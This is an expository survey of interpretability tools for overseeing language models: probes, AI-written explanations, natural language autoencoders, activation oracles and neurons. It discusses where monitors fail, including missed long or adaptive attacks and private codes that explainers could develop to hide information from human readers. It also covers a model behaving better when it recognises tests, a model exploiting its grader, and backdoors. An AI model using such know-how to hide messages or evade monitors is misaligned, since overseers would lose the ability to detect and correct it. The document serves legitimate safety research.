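The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. On its own, the attack averages 10. Inside a 900,000-token input, the attack tokens still score 10, but the average is (100 × 10 − 899,900)/900,000, or about −0.999, which is almost the same as the score of harmless code.

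Taking the highest score from a moving average fixes this, but longer conversations then have more chances to produce one high score. A linear probe used this way missed 1.73% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security. The better probe in the table learns which tokens to weight most and takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It still misses many disguised attacks, and none of the methods tested reliably stops an attacker who adapts to it.

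Kramár and colleagues got the best results when the probe passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every case. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that adding a language model consistently improved on probes alone, and that a few labelled examples from where a probe will be used could make it noticeably better.

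### What an alarm is worth

Test sets usually contain similar numbers of honest and deceptive examples, but deception in deployment may be rare. Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations, raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and monitors traffic in which one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.

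Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one honest conversation in 1,050. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would hardly help, because the other 999 alarms come from honest conversations.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a monitor may check every step. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, an honest agent that takes 50 steps has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), if errors at different steps are independent. Errors in the same episode probably occur together, which would lower the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

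### Does a probe save the work of understanding the model?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team argues for useful tools built on partial understanding and judged by measurable tasks. It cites Anthropic researchers who learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a full account of how the model works. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers suppressed the direction in its activations associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

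*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* objects that such tools only postpone the work of understanding the model. Researchers can train a probe on examples of deception without understanding deception, but to validate it they need cases in which the model is known to be deceiving. Establishing this may require the same knowledge of the model's internal state that the probe was supposed to make unnecessary. If researchers prompt a model to deceive, the probe may detect signs of the prompt rather than deception. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need to know how the probe scores harmless models with similar training, or they cannot tell whether a high score is unusual.

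Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that strengthens this argument. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. The lies that matter most may be the ones that no current method detects, and a probe's score on detectable lies is only indirect evidence of how well it would catch them.

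The objection is weaker where people can judge the answer from the text. Its author considers probes highly reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and thinks extensive behavioural tests may eventually be enough to label deception too. Consistent with this, Google knew which inputs contained attacks, so it could discover that its linear probe missed 99% of long attacks.

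Defenders of probes can also reply that a detector doesn't have to settle the question alone. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several. They consider the strong hope well out of reach but the weak one plausible. The base-rate example supports this view. An alarm raises the probability of deception 87-fold, from 0.1% to 8.7%. If a second monitor that catches 90% of deceptive cases with 1% false alarms then reviews the 1,094 flagged conversations, it flags about 86 deceptive conversations and 10 honest ones, so nearly 90% of the final alarms are correct. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is more plausible for a probe and a text reader than for two similar probes.

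The 95% detection rate might not carry over to the model in question. The 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on models trained to lie, which with 1% false alarms would mean detecting only 5% of lies. An alarm would still raise the probability of deception from 0.1% to 0.5%, enough to justify a quick second check. But the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 0.096%, compared with 0.005% for a probe that detects 95% of lies. Both probes would flag 1% of honest traffic, so a developer could not tell from the alarm rate there which one was in use.

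## Can explanations written by language models be trusted?

A probe can detect only what its builders trained it to detect, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of unlabeled features. Language models can help with both problems by writing descriptions of single features or of whole activations. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a clear description can still be wrong.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

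Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted to explain neurons, the individual units of a network, and used GPT-4 in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads snippets of text, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. It sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
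3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Suppose a neuron's real activity on "The ship left the harbour" is 0, 8, 2, 0, 5. From the explanation "words about sailing", the simulator predicts 0, 9, 0, 0, 6, which scores 0.97. From the explanation "verbs", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which would score −0.16.

The team explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations further and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

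*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) adapted the method to SAE features. Its explainer model reads 40 snippets that activate a feature, and explaining a million features costs about $200. Since each feature is inactive on almost all text, the paper replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a model reads the explanation and decides whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the explanation fits them.

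These scores depend on the texts that activate a feature, so they can miss how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

### Passing the test without reading the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) found a problem with the test questions. The paper examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. The software had cut out each passage around the feature's strongest response, so the peak fell exactly on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating passages. The marks nearly always included the middle token in these passages and almost never did in the others.

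A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. Counting the marks gave 0.969.

OpenAI's original data allowed a different shortcut. For each neuron, the files list the five sequences with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity on only those five gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

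So a good score alone does not show that an explanation is good. But the evidence does not show that the scoring models exploited a shortcut. GPT-4 never saw the order of the sequences, and on the 16 fuzzing items per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen also had to reconstruct them from the website's code. When Chen assumed random positions for the marks on non-activating passages, the middle-token rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the models. Chen also could not show that the shortcut changes which features score best.

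The remedy is fairly simple. Chen cut new passages at random positions, which removed the clue about the middle token, and compared real explanations with ones shuffled between features. One commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using the shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the features, and a comparison like this can measure how much.

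Even with better test questions, one language model is still grading another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that there are no ground-truth explanations to compare against, so the grader's errors may go unnoticed. Their system collects explanations from three models and scores from three metrics, treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and directs people to the features most worth inspecting. They acknowledge that models may agree because they share a bias. They also cite research in which models writing feature labels misled a model reviewing them.

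### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, have a built-in test that requires no grader. The second half of an NLA, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's text, and the test measures how closely the result matches the original.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, which has never received one of its own later activations as input, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of each shortened text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns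 to produce the activation from the description.

Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its description is a guess about what the target model might be representing. For example, one text about Korean history breaks off partway through the name "Joseon", and Claude's description mentions the formal historical style and the need to complete the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt steers Claude toward certain answers and introduces unknown biases.

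The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no descriptions from Claude. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like those that led to smaller prediction errors. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

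The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), the same measure of reconstruction that researchers use for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average, and the rebuilt versions lie at a mean squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Anthropic's NLAs.

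The explanations also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying texts from their explanations rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind. These tests can therefore show that one NLA is better than another, but not that an NLA reveals something a reader of the text would miss.

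### How often the explanations are wrong

Anyone can check what an NLA explanation says about the text that the target was reading. For a couplet about a rabbit, Anthropic found an explanation that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. On ordinary texts, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA was much more reliable about general themes than about specifics:

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported | Not supported |
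|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% | 36% |
| Entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% | 72% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% | 76% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and give little weight to any single claim.

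The rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. One might have expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false and unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims.

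The same explanations were still informative. Given only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the text, another language model picked the right one at least 96% of the time. One text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its explanation correctly described the text as being about someone's real name, but gave the name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Scott Gellell.

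These percentages do not measure how often an NLA is wrong about the target's thinking. If a model planned to end a line with "rabbit" and the explanation correctly included that plan, a grader might mark the claim as unsupported because the word wasn't yet in the text. Nobody can check claims about plans against the text, so they have no comparable error rate.

Lek and colleagues show that training can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must answer with a vector of length 1. The mean squared error is 2 whatever it answers. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the lowest possible mean squared error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for including this true and useful information.

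Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose (1, 0). On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations kept about the same amount of useful information. The other two models also improved, but over 70% of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

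### What happens when an NLA starts from falsehoods

Claude's guesses may shape the explanations, so researchers tested what happens when the guesses are bad. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Anthropic's code but a fifth as many documents. Their control NLA, with the normal warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70. They then changed only what Claude wrote.

The sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was first added to every description. After the warm start, the verbaliser ended every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of 780 training steps.

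They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. One description compared completing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and within 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither with affection, and at least one of those was about Carthage College.

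These results are encouraging because an overseer would not want an NLA to attribute Claude's opinions to the target, and training removed an opinion that the target almost certainly didn't hold. This probably happened because explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without giving the reconstructor any information about a particular one.

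In the last test, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the resulting NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody knows what is true of the activation.

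| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA very slightly more truthful and the normal one much less truthful. Training removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, which is why it removed the text about Carthage. False statements can remain because they may still help it.

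There are two likely reasons why false explanations help the reconstructor. They may contain a few true statements that provide most of the useful information. Even when Claude was trying to say only false things, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained on just the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

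The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a larger NLA is wrong, but they show that users can't infer an NLA's error rate from its FVE.

### Testing for a private code

If the two halves of an NLA can learn any regular pattern, they might develop a code that human readers misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. If the information were hidden in the exact wording or order, these changes should have lowered the FVE sharply. They lowered it only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to a few sentences lowered the FVE more, but shortening also removes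 ordinary information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't think this result is guaranteed to last. They expect that enough training would eventually produce hidden encoding. In early experiments without a warm start, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their FVE rose.

These tests would also miss a code that uses false content instead of unusual wording. For example, the two halves might come to use "a red door" to indicate that a text is about a dog. A French translation would still mention a red door, so the reconstructor could still recover the topic. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that codes of this kind developed in all five runs of standard training, in small models trained on made-up stories where every fact was known.

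Dingeto detected private codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the statements in the coded parts of the explanations. With the separately trained one, this fell to 8% to 23%, while true statements kept their effect. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction seemed to depend mostly on the gist of an explanation and on few of its specific claims. Private codes can therefore form, but there is no good evidence yet that they have formed in the NLAs people use.

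An NLA can mislead even if its explanations contain no hidden code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A catalogue number identifies a book without describing it, and an inaccurate description might also identify a book if no other book has the same description.

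Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure the difference on one released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the judge chose the right explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed to a false one, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given that there were just 35 such comparisons. The study also assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. Many NLA claims are false, so some comparisons may have had no true option.

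### Activation oracles

An NLA may write several hundred tokens about an activation without mentioning what the overseer wants to know. Activation oracles avoid this by answering questions. Researchers train them on activations paired with questions whose answers are known from the text, such as an instruction the target had received. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), an oracle takes in a target's activation by adding a rescaled copy to its own activation. Karvonen and colleagues built oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5, and tested whether they could report information that was in the activations but not in the text.

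If an overseer asks an oracle whether the target thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess a likely answer from the question. If an NLA mentions Russian, that is better evidence, because nothing in its fixed prompt suggested the idea.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some oracles with a simple method and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about making a brand name memorable.

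*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* found that an oracle's written confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, so asking for it does not help much. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words. The first does not guarantee the second, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

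### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A describer is a language model with its own knowledge. Suppose the target reads a sentence about Alice, and the describer reports that Alice is from France. The target may have represented that fact, or the describer might have recovered only the name "Alice" from the activation and guessed the rest.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first showed that some common tests cannot tell these possibilities apart. The tests ask for facts such as a country's currency. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an early kind of activation oracle answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same score the Llama model got when given only the text.

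Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which gave it facts that the describer could not know. In one version, each person's country and tastes matched what their name suggested, and the describer named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled between people, so that the names were no longer a clue, it was right only 3% of the time. In a third version, with invented countries and foods, it was never right. The third result is weaker evidence than the second, because the describer had never seen the invented words it needed, whereas the shuffled version used ordinary words.

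Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the describer and not to the target. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the invented answer for between 12% and 45% of people, depending on the question. Some of this was probably luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher figures are well above chance. They conclude that these descriptions often reflect what the describer knows.

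They tested small models and methods older than NLAs, and there is now contrary evidence. *Taboo* models are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve of these models. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the NLAs had not been trained on the fine-tuned models.

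The NLA can't have copied the word from the text, because the word isn't there. It might have inferred the word from hints, as a person could with enough hints about the moon. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the NLA the difference between a taboo model's activations and the original model's. Subtracting should cancel much of what both models represent about the text and leave what the fine-tuning added. The NLA still recovered the word for most of the taboo models.

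So describers can read some information from activations, but they can also fill gaps from their own knowledge. Neither side of the dispute has shown how to tell which happened in a given description.

### Why the describer is usually a copy

An unrelated describer would not share the target's memories, but it can be much less accurate. When Li and colleagues used Ministral, a model from a different family, to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79% to zero. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes a model's advantage at explaining itself to its architecture. A copy of the model already uses the same internal representations, which a different model has to learn to translate. The advantage is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge in the human sense.

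Using a copy of a model to explain that model's activations makes it harder to tell where an explanation came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA named the fictional study that had taught a model to exploit its grader, even though the study was not in the NLA's own training data. But they acknowledge that the NLA began as a copy of the model, so it started with implicit knowledge of the study. The name could have come from the activation or from that knowledge.

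There is some evidence that the activation affected the explanations. When the researchers trained NLAs to read a later layer of the same model, the explanations no longer mentioned the central idea, that the model was exploiting errors in the system that graded it. Those NLAs started with the same memorized information, so memorization alone doesn't explain the difference. Earlier work with SAEs also didn't find the idea at later layers.

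Despite this ambiguity, an auditor can use the answer to find out whether the model has ever learned about the study, because the copy's knowledge came from the model. But the auditor can't use it to find out what the model was representing when it wrote a particular sentence, because the copy could give the same name for an activation that did not contain it.

A copy may also share the target's limitations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger, and a verbaliser made from that model may have the same problem. The reconstructor will not necessarily expose the omission, because it is another copy of the model and is trained alongside the verbaliser. This makes the two halves of an NLA less independent than separately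 written proof checkers, which are useful because they are unlikely to share a bug.

Researchers can at least test how much a describer adds. They can give it activations from a model known to lack a piece of knowledge, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether the description still includes that knowledge. They can also give another language model the text alone and compare the answers. Both tests require researchers to know beforehand what knowledge to look for, which is often what an overseer hoped to learn from the description.

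## Do methods that train no separate tool avoid the problem?

Probes, SAEs and language-model describers are all trained tools that stand between the target model and the overseer. Researchers can also study a model without training a separate tool, by reading its own neurons, calculating a readout directly from its parameters, or training the model from the start so that people can read it.

### What one neuron writes

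In most current language models, each neuron in an MLP has three lists of numbers, all set by the model's own training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for a whole MLP. For one neuron it comes to

*s* = Swish(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

contribution = *s* × *w*

Here *h* is the incoming activation, *s* is the neuron's strength, and *g*, *u* and *w* are its three lists. Swish(*t*) = *t*/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so *g* acts as a gate.

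Suppose *g* · *h* is 3, *u* · *h* is 0.5 and *w* is (0.2, −0.4). Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the strength is 1.43 and the neuron adds (0.29, −0.57) to the model's activation. If another text changes only *u* · *h*, to −0.5, the neuron adds (−0.29, 0.57) instead. No text can make the neuron write in any other direction. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

The MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Unlike an SAE or a transcoder, a list of neurons therefore has no reconstruction error, no dictionary size to choose and no random seed. It cannot misrepresent the model's units, because the model computes with them, whereas a learned dictionary can merge two concepts that the model keeps apart. An overseer therefore has one fewer training outcome to trust. However, what each neuron responds to still depends on the model's training, which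 leaves no record of it.

### Small circuits made of neurons

In 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread described the neuron as the most natural unit of a network's computation, but hard for people to understand because many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs to separate the concepts.

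In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mixing makes neurons a worse basis for tracing a model's steps. They used subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each type of sentence, they took 300 such pairs and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb. They kept only the highest-ranking neurons, set the others to their average strength, and tested the reduced model on 40 new pairs.

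Their measure of faithfulness compares the reduced model with the full one. For example, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 if the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the reduced model prefers it by 3.8, and a model with every neuron averaged has no preference. They also ran the test in reverse, averaging only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching SAE features. This result depended on two changes from earlier work. Researchers had usually compared SAEs with the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of estimating contributions, which still gave SAEs a slight advantage.

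The comparison with SAEs therefore depends on how researchers rank the neurons. Readers can still accept a particular circuit without trusting the ranking, because the test runs the original model with the other neurons' activations replaced by averages. The test covers only short sentences built from templates. In a second experiment, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

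### Do most neurons have one job?

A small circuit helps an overseer only if people can tell what its neurons do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they usually can. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

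Part of the argument is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example came from an image model in which a car detector seemed to be spread across dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped publish it, now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car. Almost none of the neurons in the same model's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged.

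Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures are related meanings that grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as one job. It also depends on how much weight to give to weak activity, since a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

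The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

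AI research agents then experimented on individual neurons and described them in words. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because "mentions Colorado" would separate most Colorado passages from random ones without revealing how the neuron treats Utah. In a more demanding test, a neuron was removed and replaced with strengths simulated from its description. When the neuron was highly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

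Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, approached the same question by examining neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They describe a Llama neuron that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs mix hacking and the Bible, but its only effect on the output is to make the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

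Some theoretical work supports readable neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, if concepts occur sparsely and neurons can't have negative activations, the most efficient code gives each concept its own neuron. With too few neurons, the code becomes distributed. But neurons in these recent models can have negative activations, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, but not in the MLPs. The residual stream needs much more compression, and superposition in both places would create too much noise. If this is right, neurons could be readable even though the activations that probes and NLAs read pack many concepts into overlapping directions.

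### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) measured it in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study used the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

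| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A 2.9% rise in loss is a smaller absolute change when the loss is already low, so the test is somewhat stricter for large models. This may account for part of the increase.

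The reply also questions how far the Goodfire figure generalises. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which runs on every token, untouched and did not count its neurons. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

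None of this tests Cammarata's 90%, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study that would. Even if every neuron had a clear one-line description, someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 286,000 neurons would need 33 days to read the descriptions for a single token. So people may be able to understand each neuron in a large model without understanding the whole model. An overseer with a narrow question may need far fewer neurons, as with the 200 for subject-verb agreement. We don't yet know whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested also depends on a small circuit.

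Descriptions of neurons also leave out how the neurons interact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two interpretable parts can appear strongly connected in a model's parameters even though they are never active together. The connection is a side effect of sending many signals through a limited number of dimensions. Someone who read the parameters like a program would find steps that the model never runs.

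These methods can also miss rare behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters objects that results like Goodfire's depend on the texts researchers use, while much of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody expected. Tigges and colleagues themselves found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A sample of ordinary text might never reveal a second mode that appeared only when a model was deceiving someone.

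### AI systems still choose and describe the neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons whose descriptions, most activating passages and effects on the output suggested the right topic. These generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

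A Claude agent or a similarity search chose those neurons. AI agents also wrote the descriptions in Goodfire's study, and a judge model tested them. The problems with AI-written explanations therefore apply at this stage too, even though nobody trained a dictionary. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron covers what activates it but doesn't mention John, so an agent searching the descriptions for that name would miss it.

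People can't realistically take over this work. The *Neuron Persona Library* raises and lowers the activation of each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B and records how the model answers "Who are you?" Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and labelled the replies, and according to the site, no human has checked the labels.

A wrong description at least doesn't change the neuron, so anyone who doubts the description can switch the neuron off and observe the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, so this test needs a control too.

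### Is any part of the J-lens fitted?

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to work out what their neurons write. Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

The calculation starts with a derivative. A small change to an activation *h* at one layer passes through the remaining layers and changes the activations at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix *J* for each layer. Then

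lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every word or word piece, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

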